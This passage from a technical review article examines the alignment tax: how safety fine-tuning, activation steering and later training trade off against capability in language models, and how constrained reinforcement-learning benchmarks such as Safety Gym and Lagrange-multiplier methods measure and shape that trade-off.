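No study seems to have tested Young's predictions directly, which would mean measuring the angles before aligning the model, then comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. The closest measurements come from Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They worked in the opposite order, taking models that already had safety training and fine-tuning them on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning.

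Their safety direction ran from the average internal state after complying with harmful requests to the average state after refusing them. Their reasoning direction ran from incorrect solutions to correct ones. In the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the cosine between the two directions was negative in the middle and late layers, averaging about 0.13 in size. Random directions at these widths would have cosines of about 0.02 in size, so crowding alone is an unlikely explanation.

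Squaring 0.13 gives a tax rate of only 0.017. Yet the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled about doubled, from 10 to 20 percent in the smaller model and from 13 to 25 percent in the larger one. A low tax rate therefore does not guarantee a small change in behavior. Still, prompts whose representations shifted more along the safety direction tended to show larger safety losses, with rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.28.

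Zhu and colleagues then penalized movement along the safety direction during training. The rates of harmful answers returned to 10 and 11 percent, so most of the safety loss was avoidable. Scores on a graduate-level science test were 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than after training without the penalty. The original pattern, in which safety fell but reasoning did not, did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in two models from other developers, or in the 3-billion-parameter model with a different mathematics dataset. Reasoning well and refusing harmful requests do not appear to conflict in every network.

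The same experiments cast doubt on analyzing one fixed layer. In the smaller Qwen model, a penalty on layers 20 to 26 nearly eliminated the shift there, but safety did not recover because the shift persisted in other layers. Safety recovered only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32. The direction may also depend on what researchers mean by safety. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that marks a request as harmful and the direction that produces a refusal are closest around layer 12 and diverge in late layers. A model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it, as the fine-tuned Qwen models did.

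In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that safety has its own directions inside a model. They identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on a mix of mathematics problems and harmful answers, and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical accuracy. The models' internal representations of two sets of harmful prompts also sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those of mathematics prompts.

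This result is less damaging to Young's theory than it looks. If safety shares its main directions with general learning, the representation may still be linear and the tax rate may be high. Zhu and colleagues also used a difference in averages between two groups of prompts, which can exist even when both groups vary along the same directions. The result is a stronger objection to the hope that the tax rate is near zero in current models.

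Young acknowledges that the theory is local. For large shifts, the KL divergence no longer grows with the square of the distance, and the directions may rotate. The theory also describes an average over prompts, so it does not cover attackers who search for the worst one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward any method could reach for a given KL divergence from a given model, without using internal directions. Generating several answers and keeping the best came close to this limit. But a model can move far from its starting point without losing any ability, so the trade-off between reward and KL divergence is not the same as the one between safety and capability.

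### The cost of steering

Steering changes a model's behavior without training it. While the model runs, an operator adds a vector to its internal representation, multiplied by a strength r. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived bounds on both the benefit and the cost. They scored alignment as the chance of an aligned answer minus the chance of a misaligned one. If the score starts at S₀, steering raises it to at least

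tanh(kr + arctanh S₀),

where k depends on the model and on how well the steering vector separates the two kinds of answer. If the model originally answers an unrelated question correctly with probability P₀, that probability becomes at most

P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) a (1 + br²)],

where a and b depend on the model and the question. For weak steering, the alignment bound rises in proportion to r in most cases, while the correctness bound falls with r². Halving the strength therefore gives up about half of the benefit but removes three-quarters of the cost.

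The table shows an example with k = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.125. The values of k and b are in the range that fitted the experiments on Llama 2 13B, and a = 1 makes the second bound start at the true probability.

| Steering strength | Aligned answers, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 78% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 57% |

The second bound proves that strong steering must reduce capability, but only under Wolf and colleagues' assumption that the added vector acts as random noise on questions unrelated to the behavior. In Young's theory, by contrast, a shift at right angles to every capability reduces none of them. Wolf and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not necessarily create random noise of this kind, so their bound does not apply to every learner. Their other main assumption is that a straight boundary separates aligned from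 misaligned answers inside the network. Whether this holds depends partly on the task (which answers count as aligned) and partly on how the learner represents those answers.

Later work has reduced the loss of capability by changing how the steering is done. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traced the loss in one type of steering to changes in which parts of the text the model attends to, and reduced it by limiting those changes. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering OLMo 3 7B only at the start of its answer kept most of the control and preserved more of its general ability than steering throughout. In one case, steering at the last token of the prompt was enough to make the model begin with "Sorry" and continue refusing without further steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) sets a limit on capability loss and searches for the layer and strength that change each behavior most within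 that limit.

Side effects do not obviously disappear in larger models. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered refusal in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and social behaviors were the most sensitive at every size. This is only weak evidence against incidental crowding as the only cause, because the paper compared which behaviors changed most, not whether the changes shrank as the models grew.

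### Bounds for fine-tuning on two goals

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyzed a developer who fine-tunes on a new task while trying to keep a model safe. In one approach, the developer trains on the task data and on safety data together, giving the safety data a weight λ. The capability gap is the model's prediction error on the task beyond the unavoidable minimum, and it is at most

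λ × Σ (frequency of the prompt in the safety data) × (KL divergence between its safety answers and its task answers),

where the sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. Suppose such prompts make up a tenth of the safety data, the divergence is 2 for each, and λ is 0.5. The gap is then at most 0.1. If no prompt occurs in both datasets, it is zero.

This result is an upper bound, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. It limits how large the loss can be but does not prove that there must be one. When no prompts are shared, it proves that an ideal learner has no alignment tax. The overlap between prompts and the disagreement between their answers are properties of the task and the training signal. The assumptions about the learner are that training finds the best possible solution and that the network can represent the desired answers. The proof needs a single network that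 gives the task's answers on task prompts and the safe answers on all others, much like the sorter that sends requests to two different models.

Real datasets rarely share identical prompts, so the formula would often predict no loss. Losses that occur anyway must come from the learner's limits, such as its inability to treat similar prompts differently. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues found a smaller capability gap for code, whose prompts differed most from the alignment data, than for general instructions. This fits the idea behind the theorem, but the experiment measured how similar the prompts were in subject matter, not how many were identical. The "alignment" data also consisted of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, so the experiment hardly tested refusal.

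The other approach uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the aligned model. Safety can then fall by at most that distance multiplied by the steepest rate at which safety changes near the aligned model, and both quantities describe the learner. In the experiments, this approach preserved alignment but left a larger capability gap than training on both datasets, so part of that gap came from how the developer imposed the constraint.

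### When later training erodes safety

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked why fine-tuning on harmless tasks can make an aligned model unsafe. This reverses the usual alignment tax, because training for capability can reduce safety. Their theory has three conditions. Safety must be very sensitive to changes in the model's weights along a few directions. The new training must at first move the weights almost at right angles to those directions. The curvature of the new task's loss must then bend the path toward them.

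Under these conditions, the model drifts into the sensitive directions by a distance proportional to the square of the training time t. Damage to safety grows with the square of that distance, so early in training it grows at least in proportion to t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum by 16. Protecting the sensitive directions only at the start would fail because the training path turns toward them later. The same problem could also affect methods like that of Sun and colleagues, which remove conflicts from the immediate direction of an update but do not account for curvature.

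The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only if the third condition holds. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but measuring the curvature would have taken too much computation. The proof also makes two assumptions about the learner, that the aligned model starts out optimal for safety and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. The curvature depends on both the new task and the network.

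Their experiments show how much the network matters. They fine-tuned two models on 100 mathematics problems and rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, Qwen's score rose to 3.63 and Llama's did not rise.

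Springer and colleagues also scored how far each weight update moved into the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, though it missed one made up of ordinary instructions chosen for their similarity to harmful data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness.

Springer and colleagues' theory applies when nothing in the new training rewards the model for staying safe. The joint training that Chen and colleagues analyzed does include such a reward, and an ideal learner can then stay safe and perform the new task as long as the safety prompts and task prompts do not overlap. The erosion of safety in Springer and colleagues' theory is therefore a form of forgetting, and does not show that the new task and safety are incompatible.

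## Reinforcement-learning benchmarks with a safety limit

In simulated control, the environment returns reward and cost as separate numbers at every step. Researchers can therefore measure how much a safety limit reduces reward without knowing what happens inside the network. Most of these measurements come from the task collections Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

### What the robots have to do

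OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced environments in which a robot must finish a task in a cluttered space. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes three robots called Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The task is to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of positions. The robot earns reward for getting closer to its target and for reaching it. Every step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard or touching a moving object, adds 1 to its cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random before each one, so the robot cannot memorize a route.

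Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode, which allows unsafe behavior in 2.5 percent of steps. Other researchers can choose a different limit for the same environment. Ray and colleagues kept reward and cost separate because a designer who subtracts a penalty from the reward cannot tell in advance how safe the penalty will make the robot.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection with more robots, camera input and velocity tasks. A velocity task rewards the robot for running forward quickly but adds a cost when it breaks a speed limit. The paper divides each learner's reward by that of a standard learner that ignores cost, and divides each learner's cost by the maximum permitted cost. A learner that scores 0.5 for reward and 0.8 for cost therefore earns half the standard learner's reward and incurs 80 percent of the permitted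 cost.

### How learners enforce the limit

Most of the learners in these comparisons extend one of two standard algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) improves the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in steps that keep the KL divergence from the previous policy under a cap. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has a similar effect with less computation by removing the incentive for large changes to the policy.

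The simplest extension adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalty on each unit of cost, during training. After each round, the algorithm changes λ by

η × (measured cost − cost limit),

without letting it fall below zero. With η = 0.035 and a limit of 25, a measured cost of 35 raises λ by 0.35. Because λ reacts late, the cost tends to swing around the limit, and PID control, a technique from engineering, can damp the swings.

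Each update of constrained policy optimization (CPO) selects the policy with the highest predicted reward among nearby policies (the trust region) that are predicted to meet the limit. If no nearby policy meets it, CPO ignores reward and reduces the violation as fast as it can. Projection methods such as PCPO first take a step toward higher reward and then move to the closest policy that meets the limit.

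### Early results

Ray and colleagues tested these algorithms on 18 environments with hazards. In the table, unrestricted PPO scores 1 in every column. Excess cost is the cost above the limit.

| Learner | Reward, all environments | Excess cost, all environments | Reward, Point | Reward, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
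| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.55 |

The multiplier methods came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the reward. CPO kept more reward largely because it broke the limit, a failure Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors. The results for Doggo suggest a loss caused by the learner. Doggo learned to walk and reach its goals with unrestricted PPO. PPO with a multiplier earned nothing with Doggo but kept about a third of the reward with Point, which does not have to learn to walk. A safe Doggo may need wider detours than a safe Point, but these would be unlikely to reduce the best possible reward to zero.

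On the six velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues found that PPO with a multiplier reduced safety violations by 98 percent and reward by 45 percent compared with unrestricted PPO. The loss in reward is measured against one trained learner, which may not have reached the best possible reward. On PointPush1, a box-pushing task with hazards, three learners met the safety limit and still earned 2.2 to 5.3 times as much reward as unrestricted PPO. An unrestricted robot can do anything a restricted one can, so unrestricted PPO must have been well below the best possible reward on that task.

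The tax can differ even between implementations of the same algorithm. On the velocity task for Humanoid, a simulated human body, PPO with a multiplier kept 72 percent of the unrestricted reward in Ji and colleagues' code but only 7 percent in OpenAI's older code. Both versions met the safety limit.

### Mapping the frontier

A learner trained at one limit gives a single point on a graph of reward against cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues mapped whole curves for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). In four of the tasks, the Point robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four, a simulated body runs under a speed limit.

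For each task, they trained PPO with λ fixed at each of 25 values from 0.1 to 10, using ten random seeds per value and 35 million steps per run. They averaged reward and cost over the last 5 percent of training, and the 25 averages, once smoothed, formed the task's empirical frontier.

Spoor and colleagues also compared three methods at two cost limits per task: a fixed λ chosen to suit the limit, the updating rule described above, and PID control. This brought the total to 31 settings for each of the eight tasks. With ten seeds per setting, the experiments took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 CPU core-hours.

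The slope of a frontier is the extra reward that the robot gains when the limit rises by one unit. Spoor and colleagues highlight three patterns:

- On PointCircle1, where the robot earns reward by circling between two walls, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat.
- On PointButton1, where it presses buttons, the frontier is roughly straight.
- On the velocity task for Hopper, a one-legged runner, it is steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

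A limit of 25 is therefore demanding in one task and lenient in another. Spoor and colleagues point out that a steep slope does not mean a task is hard to learn. They also describe the velocity tasks as more restrictive because their slopes are steeper, but this comparison depends on the scale of the rewards, which are in the tens for navigation and in the thousands for running. Slopes are most informative when compared within the same task.

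### Why the best method changes with the limit

Each entry in this table gives the average reward, followed by the average cost.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Updated λ | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.8 at 8.5 | 6.6 at 9.1 | 22.3 at 27.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.8 at 25.5 | 22.8 at 25.5 | 24.7 at 30.8 |
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 43.4 at 3.9 | 42.4 at 9.6 | 41.3 at 4.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 45.2 at 4.8 | 41.8 at 19.9 | 46.1 at 23.4 |
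| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 at 6.3 | 1,683 at 24.5 | 1,444 at 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 at 428.9 | 1,683 at 357.8 | 1,713 at 347.5 |

Spoor and colleagues consider the best method to be the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. On PointGoal1, where Point drives to a series of goals, updated λ is best at a limit of 10, and no method meets the limit of 25. On Hopper, updated λ is best at a limit of 25 and PID control is best at 400.

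Every method misses its target cost by some amount, and the slope of the frontier determines how much the miss affects reward. A method that is slightly too cautious loses a lot of reward where the frontier is steep and very little where it is flat. With fixed λ on PointCircle1, the robot's cost was less than a fifth of the permitted 25, but its reward was only 2 percent lower than the winner's.

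The scoring rule exaggerates some changes in rank. On PointGoal1, two methods failed because they exceeded the limit of 25 by about half a unit of cost. Results also varied so much between seeds that a method could meet the limit on average but break it in individual runs. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of PID control, so the results may not show the technique at its best. They recommend testing every method at several limits. *SGPC*, a paper from November 2026, does this for its own learners, using limits of 25, 15 and 5.

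### What an empirical frontier proves

An empirical frontier is only a lower bound on what is achievable, and some of the measured points are demonstrably too low. As in the example of the two routes, an agent can choose at random between two policies, here at the start of each episode, and its average results then lie on the straight line between theirs. One of the policies can be to stand still. On PointGoal1, a motionless robot earns no reward and incurs no cost if it starts outside the hazards. An agent that stands still in 61 percent of episodes and otherwise follows the fixed-λ policies trained for a limit of 25 would earn about 9.3 at an average cost of 10. The best method that Spoor and colleagues trained for a limit of 10 earned 6.6 at a cost of 9.1, so part of its loss came from the learner, although the gap is too small, given the variation between seeds, to be certain. The random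 choice would satisfy the benchmark's requirement as stated, but it would be a poor safety policy, since the robot still drives as dangerously as before in 39 percent of episodes.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the shape of the Hopper frontier. A true frontier for average cost can become flatter as the limit rises but never steeper, because mixing two policies would fill in any dip. The steep section above 300 must therefore come from imperfect training, noise or smoothing. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty on small problems by computing the exact optimum. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward and cost are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Linear programming, a standard method, can then find the optimum if the rules of the environment are known and the numbers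 of states and actions are manageable. The robot tasks are too large for this method.

Changing the learner also moves the frontier. Spoor and colleagues repeated the PointCircle1 experiment with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, and it reached worse combinations of reward and cost than PPO. They call the result preliminary, since it covers one task, 15 values of λ and five seeds for SAC. The result still shows that the SAC frontier includes a loss that the task did not require.

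*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) provides a broader comparison, testing 12 methods on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. It introduces a method, also called CSPO, that corrects excess cost more strongly where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy. On PointGoal, CSPO reached a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while PID control reached 6.4 at a cost of 25.1. Spoor and colleagues' version of PID control reached 24.7 on what appears to be the same task, though at a cost of 30.8. A method's settings can matter as much as its algorithm, so its name does not fully specify the learner.

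### When a speed limit caps the reward

Velocity tasks give the clearest reason to expect the task itself to reduce reward. Suppose an unrestricted robot runs at 4 meters per second, the speed limit is 2, and the robot may exceed it in 25 of 1,000 steps. Its highest possible average speed is (975 × 2 + 25 × 4) / 1,000, or 2.05 meters per second. If reward is proportional to speed, even the best learner loses about 49 percent of the reward under this limit.

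Results for Ant, a four-legged runner, are consistent with such a ceiling. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, seven of the eight methods with a limit reached between 51 and 55 percent of unrestricted PPO's reward. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, five methods reached rewards between 3,043 and 3,232 at costs no higher than 25.3, and Spoor and colleagues' PID version reached 3,332 at a cost of 18.6. Related algorithms could score alike because they share a flaw, but here the reward rule gives an independent reason to expect a ceiling. The projection method PCPO fell well below it in both comparisons, with 38 percent of PPO's reward in the first and a reward of 1,729 in the second, so most of that additional loss is due to the learner.

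A ceiling also means that the measured tax can rise as learners improve. If better training lets the unrestricted robot run at 5 meters per second instead of 4, the restricted robot can still barely exceed 2, so the gap between them grows even though neither learner has become worse at staying safe.

### Limits of zero

An average of 25 unsafe steps is unacceptable if each one means a collision with a person. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) therefore sets the limit to zero on five navigation tasks at the highest difficulty and on two velocity tasks.

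CPO can get stuck under such a limit even when a safe and rewarding policy exists. For example, a corridor might lead to a reward but have one dangerous turn. An agent that sometimes takes the wrong turn can reduce its wrong turns most quickly by avoiding the corridor. Under CPO, its chance of entering never rises, so it misses the reward it could have earned by learning the right turn.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the greatest available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve reward. Wagner and colleagues set this fraction to 75 percent in their main experiments. They proved that, in any problem with finitely many states and actions, an idealized version eventually reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward compatible with it. The practical version relies on approximations that the proof does not cover.

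They compared it with ten other methods. The table gives results for four learners on two of the tasks.

| Learner | CarCircle2 reward | CarCircle2 episodes with no violation | PointGoal2 reward | PointGoal2 cost | PointGoal2 episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | 1.0 | 99% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| PPO with multiplier | 8.7 | 86% | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
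| TRPO with multiplier | 13 | 81% | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |

On CarCircle2, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned nearly eight times the reward, so most of the reward CPO lost there was due to the learner. On PointGoal2, CPO did worse than a robot that stands still outside the hazards, which would have no safety violations and a reward of zero.

On the harder tasks, more safety still meant less reward for SB-TRPO, and the tradeoff followed a nearly straight line when Wagner and colleagues varied the required fraction from 0.6 to 0.9. Most other methods fell below this line or earned negative rewards. No method came close to perfect safety on these tasks, even those that sacrificed nearly all their reward. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the methods share some problems, particularly infrequent cost signals and noisy estimates of how to improve. If so, a better learner could improve on even SB-TRPO's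 tradeoff.

Relaxing the limit did not reliably recover the reward either. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for the other methods, those methods became less safe on the easier tasks without gaining much reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly.

### World models and other policy designs

Some learners build a world model, a learned simulation in which they can try out plans before acting. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that its agent, SPOWL, earned high rewards with almost no safety violations. Another world-model agent, SafeDreamer, made little progress on goal tasks for Ant and Doggo, where several methods without a world model did learn. A world model alone therefore does not remove the trade-off.

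In the same comparison, PPO with a multiplier earned less reward and had a higher cost at a limit of 2 than at a limit of 25, which is a clear failure of the learner. A tighter limit can lower the best possible reward, but it does not explain the higher cost. All methods had at most 5 million training steps, a seventh of what Spoor and colleagues allowed, so longer training might have removed some of the loss.

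The form of the policy can also create a loss. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead and the robot can safely pass on either side. Many learners use a Gaussian policy, which draws actions from a bell curve around one preferred action. If the curve covers both sides, it also covers the obstacle. A diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action, can make passing on the left and on the right both likely while keeping a crash unlikely.

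*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses such a policy. On two Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks, its method had the lowest cost of those compared, with competitive reward. The method also requires safety at every step instead of limiting average cost, and it switches to reducing the worst violation when safety is out of reach. The result therefore combines the effects of a new policy design, safety requirement and update rule.

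*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to take a target reward and a target cost as inputs, so a user can change a policy's safety limit without retraining it. The policy learns from recorded data, which adds another possible source of loss, because the recordings may contain few examples of behavior that is both safe and effective.

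*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also learns from recordings, and it compares its method with an earlier transformer of this kind. On PointCircle1, the transformer earned a scaled reward of 0.58 at a scaled cost of 0.82. Both versions of the paper's method earned slightly less reward at lower cost. On PointButton1, the transformer earned 0.53 at a cost of 2.99, while one version of the paper's method earned only 0.03 at a cost of 0.50. The paper also trained one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost. When the policies used separate networks, the cost-minimizing policy avoided so many actions that its reward was low, and in one version negative. It became less conservative when the two policies shared part of their network.

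## Lagrange multipliers: why they oscillate and what the remedies recover

On the benchmarks, learners that used a Lagrange multiplier often met the cost limit but lost much of their reward. Some of that loss comes from the multiplier, which tends to swing up and down during training instead of settling. The two-route example shows how this happens. Its best reward under the limit is exactly 7, so it also shows how much a remedy recovers.

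### From a limit to a price

The agent takes the risky route with probability p, and its average cost, which is also p, may not exceed 0.25. The Lagrangian combines reward and limit in one formula:

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.25).

The last term subtracts λ for each unit of cost above the limit and adds λ for each unit below it. At a fixed λ, the agent maximizes L. Raising p from 0 to 1 increases the reward by 4 and lowers the last term by λ, so the agent should always take the risky route if λ is below 4 and never take it if λ is above 4. If λ is exactly 4, L is 7 for every value of p.

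To find the right λ, let d(λ) be the highest L that the agent can reach at a given λ. This is 10 − 0.75λ up to λ = 4, and 6 + 0.25λ beyond it. It never falls below 7, because the best policy within the limit scores 7 at any λ. Its lowest point, at λ = 4, therefore equals the best reward under the limit. The search for this lowest point is the dual problem. The slope of d is the limit minus the agent's cost, so a downhill step of size η gives the standard update from the benchmarks:

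λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit)).

Suppose η is 1 and λ starts at 3.85.

| Round | λ | Route | Reward | Cost | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | Risky | 10 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 4.60 | Safe | 6 | 0 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 4.35 | Safe | 6 | 0 | 4.10 |
| 4 | 4.10 | Safe | 6 | 0 | 3.85 |

After four rounds λ is back at 3.85, and the cycle repeats forever. The average reward is 7 and the average cost is 0.25, which is the best possible result. No single policy in the cycle achieves it, because the policy from round 1 has four times the permitted cost and the others earn only 6. A developer who stops training and keeps a policy that meets the limit therefore loses 1 point of reward, a loss the task does not require.

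With a smaller step of η = 0.1 and a start at 3.985, λ stays between 3.985 and 4.06, but the agent still switches completely from one route to the other.

This loss can be invisible in benchmark scores. Averaging over the end of training, as Spoor and colleagues did, would give this cycle a reward of 7 at a cost of 0.25. That point is on the true frontier, but no saved policy reaches it. Neural networks usually change their behavior more gradually than this agent, so the swings in a real training run may be milder.

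### What a zero duality gap guarantees

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of d and the best reward under the limit. In the example both are 7, so the gap is zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that constrained problems in general have no gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

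The proof relies on the fact that a single policy can match any mixture of two other policies' average rewards and costs, so the true frontier has no dips. A straight line can therefore touch the frontier from above at the required limit, and λ is the slope of that line. In principle, then, replacing the limit with a penalty weighted by the right λ adds nothing to the alignment tax.

Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero, as it was in the experiments by Wagner and colleagues, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Under the standard update, λ can then rise but never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. Violations from early training, when the robot could hardly steer, therefore keep λ high however safely the robot later behaves. A perfect optimizer could still find the best safe policy with λ that high, but in noisy training a large λ can leave the reward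 with little influence on what the policy learns.

The theorem also allows every conceivable policy, whereas a network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues bounded the resulting error. Let ε measure how closely the network can match the action probabilities of any policy, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes each step count slightly less than the one before. The dual problem's value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

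(largest reward per step + λ × largest cost per step) × ε / (1 − γ),

where λ is the right price for a slightly stricter limit. If reward and cost are at most 1 per step, λ is 4, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 5 points, out of a highest conceivable total of 100. A more flexible network reduces ε, so this loss belongs to the learner. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in common use are not flexible in the required sense, since most output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance.

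Their experiment isolates this effect. An agent on a grid had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99 percent probability. When they solved for the best path exactly at each λ, the gap nearly vanished. They then kept the map, the reward and the limit the same but made the agent treat blocks of neighboring squares as one. The gap grew as the blocks got larger, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

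None of this ensures that training ends with a good policy. Paternain and colleagues proved that the update brings d(λ) close to the best reward if the learner nearly maximizes L at every λ. The four-round cycle satisfies that guarantee, since its values of d(λ) all lie between 7.02 and 7.15, but its policies earn 10 or 6. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the result as convergence to the optimal solution, and later work has cited it as proof that multiplier methods find optimal policies.

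Uncertainty about the environment can create a true gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies agents, such as a robot whose parts may have worn, that must respect a limit under the worst case in a range of possible environments. Ma and colleagues constructed a two-state problem with a positive gap. The mixing argument fails because the policy that reproduces a given mixture can differ from one environment to the next, and the agent has to choose one policy for all of them. Ma and colleagues note that multiplier methods might still find the best policy, but the usual reason to expect this no longer holds, and they proposed a method without a multiplier.

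### The monitoring problem

Two years after the zero-gap theorem, the same four researchers published an example of its limits in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). In the example, an agent patrols two sites from a base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Flipping a coin between the two permitted moves at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

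Lagrange multipliers replace the two requirements with rewards. The agent earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at the first site and λ₂ for each step at the second. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the sites. If one multiplier is above 1 and above the other, the agent stays at that site forever. The coin-flip policy is optimal only when both multipliers equal 1, and then every other policy is optimal too. No fixed pair of multipliers makes the required behavior the only optimal one, and the standard update just moves the agent from one wrong policy to another.

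Such ties are probably common, because constrained problems often require a randomized policy. An unconstrained problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, so at the correct multiplier the required randomized policy must tie with a deterministic one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that adjusting the multiplier does not, in general, lead to an optimal policy.

Their remedy is to make the multiplier λ an input to the policy. During training, the agent learns what to do at many different values of λ. After deployment, the update keeps running and the policy receives the current λ, which records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. In the two-route example, the policy would take the risky route when λ was below 4 and the safe one when it was above. The deployed agent would therefore go through the cycle and earn 7 on average, recovering the missing point because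 the learner has one more input.

With an ordinary multiplier method, the policy has to relearn its behavior each time a multiplier changes. In one run on the monitoring problem, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. λ₁ kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger. A policy that has already learned how to respond to every multiplier value can switch immediately.

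Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested their method on a square area with four regions that needed at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the agent's time. All 100 test runs met all four requirements. The agent earned no reward for anything else, so the test does not measure how much reward the method preserves. Only a theorem covers reward. It guarantees that the long-run average meets every limit and that the reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible distance from a limit. In the two-route example with η = 1, the theorem allows a loss of 0.28, but the actual cycle loses no reward.

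With this method, the agent must keep measuring its cost after deployment, and it is safe only on average, because it takes the risky route on every fourth trip. A developer could instead store all the policies from training and pick one at random for each trip. This gives the same averages, but storing thousands of networks is impractical. Averaging their weights into one network would not work, because the combined network does not behave like the average of the originals.

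### Why the price arrives late

Most learners improve the policy in small steps and never fully optimize it for the current λ. In the two-route example, suppose that p rises at a rate of 4 − λ and λ rises at a rate of p − 0.25. Both then swing around their correct values indefinitely, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind p. λ is only just passing 4 when p peaks, and by the time λ peaks, p has already fallen back to its limit of 0.25. The high λ then pushes p well below the limit.

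Control engineers know this pattern from integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error. A heating system of this kind would keep running after the room reached the right temperature, because it would still be making up for the earlier cold. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed the same quarter-cycle delay while training the four-legged Doggo robot. They replaced the standard update with

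λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost),

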